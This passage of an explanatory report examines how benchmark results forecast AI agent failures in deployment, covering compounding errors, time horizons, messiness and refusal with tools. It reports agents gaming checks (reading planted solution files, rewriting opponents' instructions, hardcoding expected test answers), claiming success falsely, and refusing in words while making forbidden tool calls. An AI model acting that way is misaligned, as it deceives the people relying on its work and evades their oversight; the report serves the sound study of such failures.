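A company can match the test's settings exactly and still give its agents harder tasks than any in the test. Testers prefer short, well-specified tasks because they are cheap to run and mark, but companies also have jobs that take days, with vague instructions and no agreed way to tell when the work is finished. To forecast failures on such jobs, they have to extend a pattern in the test results to tasks unlike those tested. Patterns that fit the results equally well can give very different forecasts.

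### Mistakes that add up over long tasks

Suppose model E makes a fatal mistake in 1% of steps and model F in 2%. If mistakes are independent, the chance that a run of n steps contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the chance of a mistake at each step.

| Steps | E fails | F fails | Difference | Failure ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2.0 | 2.0 |
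| 10 | 10% | 18% | 9 points | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 87% | 23 points | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 300 | 95% | 99.8% | 5 points | 1.05 | 22 |

These measures all change with task length. After 300 steps, both models nearly always fail, so the failure ratio is close to 1, while the odds ratio has grown to 22. The ratio between the logarithms of the success rates, however, stays constant at ln 0.98 / ln 0.99, or about 2.01. At any length, F's success rate equals E's raised to that power.

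In the earlier example, model A failed 1% of runs in the test and 30% in deployment, and model B failed 4% in the test. If A fails more often in deployment only because the company's tasks have about 35 times as many steps, B will fail 77% of runs there. This is a sixth possible forecast for B, compared with 64% from assuming a constant odds ratio.

The calculation assumes that one mistake ruins a run. Suppose F notices and repairs three quarters of its mistakes and E repairs none. F's rate of unrepaired mistakes is then 0.5% per step. Over 100 steps, F fails 39% of the time and E fails 63%, so the ranking reverses. Models do differ in their ability to recover from mistakes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sorted failed runs by cause in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study from the AI testing nonprofit METR. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted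 for 12 of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. A test made of single steps cannot measure this ability because it gives a model no chance to recover.

Mistakes may also cluster in a few runs. If all of E's mistakes fall in the same 1% of runs, E fails in 1% of runs, however long they are. Cheating seems to cluster in this way. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier games. The secret word was in a file that the models could find and read. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again, so extrapolating from the per-game rate would overstate the number of ten-game runs with any cheating. But the first cheat often came only after several games, so a test of single games could miss it.

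### Models that worsen at different speeds

Difficulty can also affect one model more than another. Suppose the log-odds of failure on a task of difficulty d are −4 + d for model G and −3 + 0.5d for model H.

| Difficulty d | G fails | H fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 27% | 18% |
| 4 | 50% | 27% |

H fails more than twice as often as G on the easiest tasks, but G fails almost twice as often as H on the hardest. A tester who used only easy tasks could therefore get the ranking wrong for hard ones, no matter how many times they ran the tests. None of the five formulas for holding a gap constant would help, because all of them preserve the ranking. The tester has to include tasks at two or more levels of difficulty and measure how quickly each model gets worse as tasks get harder.

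METR's work gives some evidence on how common such crossings are. It measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs for it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues estimated it by fitting a curve of this form to each model's results:

log-odds of success = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon and β is the slope. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, the average slope on the original software and research tasks is about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. If two models have the same slope, the ratio of their odds of failure is the same at every task length, so their curves never cross.

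On those tasks and on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, METR found similar slopes for weak and strong models. That supports applying the odds ratio from short software tasks to longer ones, at least within the range tested. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the slopes differed. Questions that took people longer were clearly harder for GPT-4 Turbo but barely harder for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of them correctly.

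Length is also a poor measure of difficulty for some work. METR found that models did only slightly worse on questions about long videos than on questions about short ones. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether o1 could do it. A company would not be able to forecast failures on its expensive tasks by extrapolating from its cheap ones.

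Even where task length predicts failure well, the estimated horizon at high reliability depends on the choice of curve. Take a model with a 50% horizon of two hours. With a slope of 0.6, the logistic curve above puts its 99% horizon at about 36 seconds. If mistakes instead occur at a constant rate per minute, its 99% horizon is about 1 minute 44 seconds, roughly three times as long. METR's data are too noisy to rule out other curves. METR estimated in a January 2026 note on the method's limitations that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths. Marking errors would also have to affect far fewer than 1% of the tasks, or a perfect model would appear to fail.

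### Failures that repeat and failures that vary

Two models with the same failure rate may need different remedies. Suppose one model always gets the same 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and another gets each question wrong in a random 10% of runs. If a company asks every question three times and takes the majority answer, the first model still fails 10% of the time, but the second fails only 2.8% of the time. The first model therefore fails about 3.6 times as often in deployment, even though the two had the same failure rate in the test.

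Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this difference by splitting a model's error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the right answer and the model's average answer over many runs. Variance measures how much the answers scatter around that average. Error incoherence is variance as a share of total error. With answers coded as 0 and 1, both models above have an error of 0.10. The first model's error is all bias, so its error incoherence is 0%. The second model's bias² is 0.1², or 0.01, and its variance is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, so its error incoherence is 90%.

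Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question from several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The tasks included science questions, software bugs and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But when they split the runs on each question into a longer and a shorter half, variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, even though both halves were about equally accurate.

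Hägele and colleagues gave general-knowledge questions to Qwen3 models of different sizes and ranked the questions' difficulty by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were also more consistent from run to run on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. A company that moves to a larger model may therefore be able to fix its remaining failures on easy tasks one by one, while its failures on hard tasks keep changing from run to run.

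Averaging several answers from o4-mini to the science questions reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, as expected. Repeating the work helps less on hard tasks than this result might suggest, because an agent can't average over several attempts once it has done something irreversible, such as deleting a shared file.

These results do not mean that deliberate-looking failures such as reward hacking will fade as tasks get harder. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with a clear target, and they believe the goals used in training matched the intended goals reasonably well. Where those goals differ, they expect bias to become the larger part of the error as models improve. A model that has learned to satisfy the check instead of doing the task will make that error consistently.

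### Cheating on harder tasks

A different kind of experiment supports Thaman's finding that models cheat more on harder variants of a task. Roth and colleagues gave models simple text games with planted ways to cheat, such as a file containing the solution or a bug in the game's code. A program recorded every use of these shortcuts, so nobody had to judge whether a run was dishonest. The researchers set five levels of difficulty for three games. In Wordle, for example, the number of guesses fell from six to two, and in the Tower of Hanoi the number of disks rose from three to seven. For most of the five models and most games, cheating became more common at each level. Each combination of model, game and level had only ten runs, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

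Hiding the shortcut had the opposite effect. Roth and colleagues placed the Wordle solution in six positions, from a file that the instructions pointed out to an encrypted one deep in a maze of folders. The models cheated less as the file got harder to find. Two models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, cheated in every run when the instructions gave the location and in none of the others. A test that used only one position would therefore have put their cheating rate at either 100% or zero.

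The type of shortcut mattered too. The table shows how often four of the 12 models on their leaderboard cheated. The last two columns come from games between two players:

| Model | Read the solution | Used a bug | Read the opponent's instructions | Changed the opponent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 3% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 8% | 34% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56% | 32% | 26% | 0% |
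| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 6% |

Gemini used bugs less often than any other model on the leaderboard but was the most likely to change its opponent's instructions. Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's cheating in one setting does not predict its cheating in another. Each rate comes from only a few dozen runs, so small differences mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 56% versus 0%. Roth and colleagues also acknowledge that some uses of a bug may have been accidental.

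A fixed test can hide the effect of difficulty when models improve. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 hard programming problems along with the files that tested their solutions, which the agents could read or edit. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less. Gabor and colleagues warn that the problems may have become too easy for these models, which may now cheat on harder tasks instead.

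Suppose both versions of a model cheat on 20% of the tasks they can't solve honestly and never on the others. The old version can solve tasks of up to one hour, and the new version tasks of up to eight hours. On a test made of two-hour tasks, cheating falls from 20% to zero. A company that keeps giving its agents two-hour tasks will see the same improvement, but one that starts assigning the new version 12-hour tasks will still see cheating on 20% of them. To forecast for the second company, a tester would need to compare the old version's cheating on two-hour tasks with the new version's cheating on longer tasks that are just as hard for it.

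Nine of Gabor and colleagues' problems were ambiguous. Their tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions, and a few were almost impossible to pass without cheating. The table shows how often three commercial agents wrote the expected answers directly into their programs:

| Agent | 145 clear problems | 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex | 0.7% | 44% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | 2.1% | 33% |
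| Google's Gemini CLI | 0% | 22% |

These percentages come from too few cases to show which agent cheats most. Codex did this once on the clear problems and Claude Code three times, and on the ambiguous ones the counts were four, three and two. But the results do show that a forecast based only on clear problems would be far too low for a company whose tests are often wrong.

It would be natural to conclude that the harder the honest route, the more an agent cheats. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BaitBench*, found a more complicated pattern. They asked seven agents to build prediction models from tables of data and to get the best possible score on a public test. Each kind of task had a shortcut that raised the public score but was useless on fresh data:

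- In the first kind, many rows came from the same source, such as one user. An agent could look up that user's past results instead of predicting new ones. Agents cheated in 82.5% of judgments.
- In the second, the training data contained near copies of the test rows, and the figure was 72.5%.
- In the third, the right answers were coin flips. No honest method could do better than 50%, yet the figure was only 16.3%.

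The impossible task had the least cheating, whereas in EvilGenie the near-impossible problems had the most. Part of the difference may come from how Prasad and colleagues defined cheating. They told their two graders, both language models, not to count reading the test answers as cheating unless the final solution depended on it. The graders also agreed least on the impossible task.

Larger datasets make the task easier to do honestly, and cheating fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000. But it did not fall in the tasks with repeated users. Prasad and colleagues suggest that looking up a user remained the easiest way to get a high score, however much data the agent had.

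A model can seem more honest than another because it gives up more often. GPT-5.4 cheated 2.4 times as often as Kimi K2.5 (50.0% of runs versus 20.8%), but Kimi recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. Among runs with at least one experiment, the gap almost disappeared, with GPT-5.4 at 50.0% and Kimi at 46.8%. A company that got Kimi to keep working would probably see more cheating.

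One way to combine these results is to treat the cheating rate as a product:

cheating rate = share of runs where the honest route looks too hard × share of those where the agent finds a shortcut × share of those where it takes the shortcut

With invented values of 10%, 50% and 40% for the three shares, the test's cheating rate is 2%. If a company's tasks are harder and the first share rises to 60%, the rate is 12%. If the company's shortcuts are also better hidden and the second share drops to 5%, the rate is 1.2%, which is lower than in the test even though the tasks are harder. A company can estimate the first two shares from its own tasks more easily than it can detect cheating.

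### Messy tasks

Real work often differs from test tasks in ways that neither length nor a difficulty setting captures. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 such differences, which they call messiness factors. The factors include irreversible mistakes, limited resources, an environment that changes while the agent works, other agents that exploit its errors, unclear scoring and no way for the agent to check its answer. A task scores one point for each factor it has.

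Kwa and colleagues' own tasks were fairly clean, with an average messiness score of 3.2 and none above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on equally long but cleaner ones, by about 8 percentage points for each messiness factor.

The drop of 8.1 percentage points per messiness factor cannot simply be extended to real work. If an agent succeeds in half of the tasks with a messiness score of 3.2, subtracting 8.1 points per factor gives a success rate of 3% at a score of 9 and −21% at a score of 12. A negative success rate is impossible, and no task in the study was messy enough to check the 3% prediction. Kwa and colleagues offer the 8.1-point figure only as a rough description of their data.

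On tasks that took people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the cleaner and the messier half, but they were lower in the messier half. A forecaster could therefore have used the improvement on cleaner tasks to predict the improvement on messier ones, but would have been too optimistic in assuming equal success rates. The collection was clean overall, and even its messier half was much cleaner than most jobs.

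The effect of messiness may be smaller for later models, because Kwa and colleagues chose factors that they expected to trouble the models of the time. They also found that one task became easier for an agent when they made it messier. The agent had to find a fact in a folder of research papers, and they replaced the file names with meaningless ones and removed a hint about which paper to read. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The hint had named the "AR report", but the file used a slightly different name. With the hint, o1 often searched for exactly those words, found nothing and guessed. This is only one task, but it is a reason to be careful about using human difficulty to forecast which tasks an agent will fail.

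### Automatic marking and full marking

Messy work is also harder to mark. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared two ways of marking one agent on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the developers' automatic tests in 38% of runs (95% confidence interval ±19 points). The developers had written these tests for their own solutions, and the agent could not see them.

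METR then reviewed one run by hand for each of 15 tasks and asked whether the project could accept the work as it stood. The answer was no in every case, including the four runs that had passed the automatic tests:

| Problem | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
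| Formatting and similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the automatic tests was a good sign that the main function worked, but it was almost no help in predicting whether the rest of the work was good. The failure rate was 62% when success meant passing the tests and 100% when it meant being ready to use. A second model that failed the tests half as often could also have produced nothing usable. The ratio between the two models' failure rates would then have been 2 under the first standard and 1 under the second, even though the tasks were the same.

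The sample of 15 tasks is small. If agents really produced acceptable work in 18% of such tasks, METR would still have had about a 5% chance of finding none. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and the faults were often quick to fix. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish the work that had passed the tests, though these estimates are rough and the reviewers were not the projects' own developers. For a company that has people finish the agent's work anyway, repair time is a more useful measure than the share of perfect runs.

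The choice of model also limits how far the result generalizes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and Gabor and colleagues found that it cheated on clear problems much more than the other models they tested. Newer models may write better documentation.

### Time horizons in other kinds of work

A company that plans other work using a time horizon measured on software tasks can greatly overestimate what a model can do. METR estimated time horizons from published scores on nine benchmarks. The best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics competitions and programming, but horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require operating a computer by looking at its screen.

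Progress was more uniform. Horizons for software were doubling every few months, and those for screen-based work were growing about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Many of the estimates are noisy, and some assume that the slope for software applies elsewhere.

All of these figures except Tesla's come from benchmarks. METR expects real work to be harder than benchmark tasks in the same field, but it does not know by how much, or whether the gap is constant or growing. This matters for forecasts. Suppose horizons are ten times shorter on real tasks than on benchmarks, and benchmark horizons double every four months. If real horizons double equally fast, they stay about 13 months behind. If they double only every eight months, they will be 80 times shorter than benchmark horizons after two years. A forecaster can't tell these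 two cases apart from a single comparison between a benchmark and real work, such as the METR marking study.

The horizon estimates are also imprecise. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because a collection of unusually easy tasks raises the estimates for all of them. This favours forecasting how models will rank over forecasting their failure rates, but METR still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best. The estimates become less precise as models improve, because the newest models succeed at most of the short tasks and longer ones are expensive to build. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

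### Equal benchmark scores and unequal work

If benchmarks measure only part of what a job requires, two models with the same score may still differ in how well they do the job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work and marked the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but on the real tasks Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

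Astra's work fell short of the standard by 35%, almost twice Fable 5.2's shortfall of about 18%. But none of the six models fully met the standard on any task, so a manager who accepted only finished work would have recorded a 100% failure rate for both and concluded that there was no gap. The difference in shortfall would still have been a good reason to prefer Fable 5.2 if the manager planned to have employees complete the work.

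The previous versions of the two models had been closer. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led on such tasks with an average of 65%. They were also nearly level on the index, with 164 points for Fable 5.1 and 166 for Astra (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). If the tasks and marking were comparable in both months, models that nearly tied on the index did equally well on the tasks in October but very differently in November.

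Hong and colleagues give several reasons why models' benchmark results differ from their performance at work. Testers design benchmarks to distinguish new models from older ones, not to compare models with employees. Testers favour tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. Epoch's tasks also require a model to gather background information and use tools, as Epoch's staff do.

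An overall index can also hide differences between fields. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A software company relying on the overall index would have ranked Astra first, even though Fable scored higher on software engineering.

This problem persists with more realistic tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they considered it bad at software engineering. In the same month, Fable 5.2 was well ahead of it on Epoch's tasks. Both rankings can be right for the work they cover, just as models G and H each lead on some tasks. A company should give more weight to the comparison whose tasks and standards are closer to its own.

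### Work that is hard to check

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in April 2026 that AI agents misbehave most on tasks that are hard to check. If so, clean tests leave out the tasks on which agents behave worst, and reweighting the test results can't correct for their absence.

Training is one reason to expect this pattern. Developers train models on tasks that a program can mark, and METR points out that any automatically marked test could also serve as a training exercise. Models therefore get more practice at satisfying automatic checks than at work the checks don't cover. This fits METR's marking study, in which agents often got the main function right but neglected the documentation. Kwa and colleagues likewise found that agents struggled without clear feedback. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required agents to work out a hidden rule, with a penalty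 for each attempt to test it.

But these failures are not necessarily misbehaviour. An agent that omits documentation may be cutting corners, or it may not know what the project expects. In the second case it is not concealing anything, and better instructions could solve the problem. METR's evidence cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Some evidence also points the other way. In BaitBench, agents cheated in more than half of the judgments even though a program calculated their scores, and the score itself gave them something to exploit. A vague request for a good report comes with no score to inflate. Reward hacking in the narrow sense may therefore be more common in work that is scored automatically, while careless work and exaggerated claims of success may be more common in work that isn't. If so, a test for one kind of failure would be a poor guide to the other kind.

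Counting failures in deployment will not easily settle the question, because people find a smaller share of the failures in work that is hard to check. Suppose a company records failures in 3% of runs for both easily checked and hard-to-check work. If its reviewers catch 90% of failures in the easily checked work and 30% in the hard-to-check work, the true rates are about 3.3% and 10%. The records would show no gap, even though the true failure rate is three times as high in the hard-to-check work.

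An experiment could provide better evidence by giving agents the same tasks with and without an automatic check they can run. Reviewers would mark every output in full without knowing which version the agent had, and would need to record false claims of success separately from honest but incomplete work. If the share of runs with false claims rose from 10% with the check to 30% without it, about 60 runs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

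## From refusing in conversation to acting with tools

Suppose the software company wants to give an agent access to its customer records, and needs to know whether the agent would misuse them if somebody asked it to. The simplest test is a conversation in which testers send the model harmful requests and a grader counts how often it refuses. The model can only write in that test, but in deployment it can also call tools, which are functions that look up a record, send an email or move money. A forecast based on the conversation assumes that a model that refuses in words will also refuse to act.

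### The same request with and without tools

To check this assumption, researchers give the same model each request twice, once in conversation and once with tools. This paired design isolates the effect of the tools, which separate chat and agent tests can't do because they contain different requests. The most important pairs are those in which the model refuses in conversation but takes the harmful action when it has tools.

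In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested two models in a simulated bank that banned transfers over $1,000 and also banned splitting a larger transfer into smaller ones. Llama 3.1 70B never suggested breaking these rules in conversation, but when given tools it broke them or tried to in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on how the request was framed. Mistral 7B suggested breaking the rules in up to 18% of conversation runs, but with tools it broke them less often than Llama under four of the five framings. A bank that chose between the two models by their conversations would therefore have picked the one that usually broke the rules more often with tools. The study covered only one task and two models, so it can't show how common such reversals are.

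Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, ran a larger comparison with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. The prompts came in groups of three: a plain conversation, a version with tools, and a version with tools that also put pressure on the model. Each model received 384 groups of harmful requests. A program checked every tool call against 20 fixed rules, such as a ban on filing a document without the required approval. These are the results for the version with tools but no added pressure (the last column follows from the other three):

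| Model | Refused in conversation | Unsafe call, all requests | Unsafe call, if refused in conversation | Unsafe call, if not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |

When given tools, models made unsafe calls for between 10% and 52% of the requests they had refused in conversation. Under pressure, the highest figure was 66%, again for Qwen.

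The models ranked differently when they acted with tools. Qwen refused more often than Command-R in conversation but made almost five times as many unsafe calls. The rank correlation between refusing in conversation and avoiding unsafe calls was −0.1, on a scale from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. With only five models, that number is very uncertain, but the reversal between Qwen and Command-R is much too large to be chance.

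A model's refusals in conversation did help predict which requests would lead to unsafe tool calls. Llama was about half as likely to make an unsafe call on requests it had refused in conversation as on requests it had not refused. For Qwen, the difference was small. A company could use a chat test to find the requests on which its chosen model is riskiest, even if the test doesn't help it choose a model.

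The pairs were not perfectly matched because only the tool versions named specific tools in their prompts, and this difference in wording may explain part of the gap. Gupta and colleagues also did not run the tool calls that models wrote; they only counted them.

### Caution and reluctance to use tools

A model can avoid unsafe calls by making few calls of any kind:

unsafe rate = share of runs with a tool call × share of those runs with an unsafe call

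Command-R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called a tool on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Some of its apparent safety therefore came from rarely using tools at all, and a company that wanted work done would try to change that. If its call rate on harmful requests rose to 40% and the calls stayed as unsafe as before, it would do worse than Llama.

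Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, studied how far a model's words and actions agree within a single run. Later papers, including Gupta and colleagues', describe this work as a comparison of conversation with tool use, but the models had tools in every run. A run counts as a GAP when both of these are true:

- The model's final message contains a refusal and reveals no private data.
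- The model attempted at least one forbidden tool call during the run.

In one such run, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried clinical data and exported a document. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models in six regulated fields, with 17,420 usable runs in all. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model. One version was neutral, one added safety instructions and one encouraged the model to use its tools. The table shows how often each model attempted a forbidden call when the request was harmful:

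| Model | Neutral | Safety instructions | Tools encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% |

When encouraged to use tools, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs but attempted a forbidden call in 211 (79%) of them. Claude did so in 7% of its refusals. A company that monitored only final messages would therefore be badly misled about GPT-5.2 and much less so about Claude. Some of these runs may be less serious than they look, because the model could have fetched the data, recognised the problem and then declined to pass the data on. A low GAP rate does not show that a model is safe, since a model that never refuses has a rate of zero. DeepSeek had a GAP rate of 1% when encouraged to use tools, although it attempted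 forbidden calls in half of its runs.

This experiment had no conversation-only version, so it can't show whether a ranking from conversation holds when the models use tools. It does show that the ranking with tools depends on the system prompt. Claude was safest under all three prompts, but GPT-5.2 was second when the prompt included safety instructions and fifth when it encouraged tool use. A buyer would need to test the models with the prompt it plans to use.

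Claude made no tool call in 74% of its neutral runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, every model stayed within the rules only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mostly from avoiding tools. That may be unfair to Claude, because the requests were harmful and making no call was the right response. Leaving out those runs removes the cases in which a model successfully refused.

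To distinguish caution about harm from a general reluctance to use tools, testers need to know how often the model calls tools for similar harmless requests. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) measured this for seven small open models by asking each either to use a web page for a harmful purpose or to summarise the same page. Mistral-7B opened the page for 95% of the harmless requests and only 8% of the harmful ones, so it was selective. It had the lowest rate of harmful tool calls of the seven models, but it often answered harmful requests from memory instead. Counting both routes, 67% of its responses to harmful requests were harmful, the third-highest rate.

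A low refusal rate can also make an agent look less safe than it is. DrugAgent, one of the science agents tested in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), refused 8.7% of harmful requests on average, but attempts to get harmful results from it succeeded only 1.3% of the time. The paper therefore treats refusals and harmful successes as separate outcomes.

### When the ranking survives

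Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated the move from conversation to action into steps. They gave eight open models harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public test for agents. At each step they kept the task the same and changed only the instructions and tools around it. The table shows how often the models refused:

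| Model | Conversation | Told it is an agent, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Told to act with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98% | 89% | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 99% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 92% | 86% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 61% |
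| Ministral-3-8B | 73% | 81% | 64% | 45% |

Telling the models that they were agents made little difference to how often they refused. Showing them the tools lowered refusals in all eight, even with an instruction to answer in prose, and accounted for 23% to 62% of the total fall. A company may therefore weaken a model's refusals just by connecting tools that it doesn't expect the model to use.

Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B were practically tied in conversation, but with tools Gemma refused eight times as often as Llama. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the first and last columns is only 0.24, partly because most conversation scores are near 100%, so small differences decide the ranking.

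The ranking held up much better in another experiment. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests with pictures to 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. On average, the models failed to refuse 32% of requests without tools and 38% with them. The rate rose for every model, by 2.3 to 12.6 percentage points, but the rank correlation between the two conditions was 0.95. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 swapped first and second place, and the other changes in rank were also small.

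Two differences could explain why this ranking held. The models' failure rates without tools ranged from 14% to 66%, which left more room for a stable order. The tools were also much less dangerous, since they only examined the picture, for example by zooming in or reading text, and the harm was still a written answer. Nobody has separated these explanations by giving the same 11 models tools that can do damage. Until then, this result is better evidence for forecasting the ranking of assistants that look things up than of agents that move money.

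Another comparison of refusals with and without tools covered only one model, so it provides no evidence about ranking. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same harmful requests as a chatbot and as an agent. It refused 58% of them as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. Rodríguez and colleagues measured a fall from 94% to 10% for the same model on a different set of harmful requests. Its refusal rate in conversation differed by 36 percentage points between the two sets, and on both it was far higher than the rate with tools.

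The failure rate in deployment also depends on how often people make harmful requests, so even an accurate refusal rate is not enough to forecast it. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a fall in refusals from 94% to 10% raises the number of harmful requests that the agent does not refuse from 6 to 90 per million. None of these studies measured the share of harmful requests in a real product. Most of the models they tested are also small, and the tools that could have done damage were simulated.

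### What changes inside the model

Researchers have studied open models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads a request, to find out why tools weaken refusals. They average the activations separately for harmful and harmless requests and take the difference between the averages as a direction. They then score each new request by how far its activations lie along that direction. Gupta and colleagues treat this score as a refusal signal, while Rodríguez and colleagues use the same kind of comparison to measure whether the model detects harm.

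In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, four of the five models had a lower average score on harmful requests with tools than in conversation. Lower scores predicted unsafe tool calls in all five. The probability that an unsafe run scored lower than a safe one was between 0.76 and 0.86, while guessing would give 0.5.

They then restored each score to its level in the matching conversation. If the weakened signal were the whole problem, this should have prevented nearly all the unsafe calls:

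| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | By making a safe call | By making no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Command-R-7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |

For four models, most unsafe calls remained. Where the repair worked, it mainly stopped the models from calling tools, and at least 80% of the calls they still made were unsafe. Gemma's 90% is based on a small number of unsafe calls. The Llama result also needs caution, because the model's unsafe rate before the repair was 61%, about twice its rate in the main test. Raising the signal further in Gemma, to the strongest setting that still gave coherent output, cut unsafe calls from 12% to 4% of harmful requests but also removed 82% of the model's harmless tool calls.

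Rodríguez and colleagues found that the models still represented harm when they had tools. A direction taken from conversations separated harmful from harmless requests in the tool setting with a score of 0.76 to 0.91 on the same 0.5-to-1 measure. But it took more harm to trigger a refusal. At the same measured level of harm, models were much less likely to refuse with tools, especially for the milder requests.

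A higher refusal threshold with tools would explain why models that look equal in conversation can differ so much in action. Suppose the harmfulness of the test requests is spread evenly from 4 to 10, and two models both refuse anything above 3 in conversation. With tools, one refuses above 5 and the other above 9. Both refuse every request in conversation, but with tools the first refuses 83% and the second 17%. For five of the eight real models, the estimated conversation threshold was below every harmful request in the test. Adding more requests of the same kind would make the conversation scores more precise but wouldn't reveal the thresholds that matter in deployment.

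The two accounts differ less than they seem to. For Llama-3.1-8B, Pan and colleagues found that the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell from 0.93 in conversation to 0.74 with tools. Rodríguez and colleagues reported 0.95 and 0.81 for the same model. The information about harm weakened, but much of it remained. Rodríguez and colleagues also found that adding tools moved activations about as much along random directions as along the harm direction. Part of the drop that Gupta and colleagues measured may therefore be a general effect of changing the prompt.

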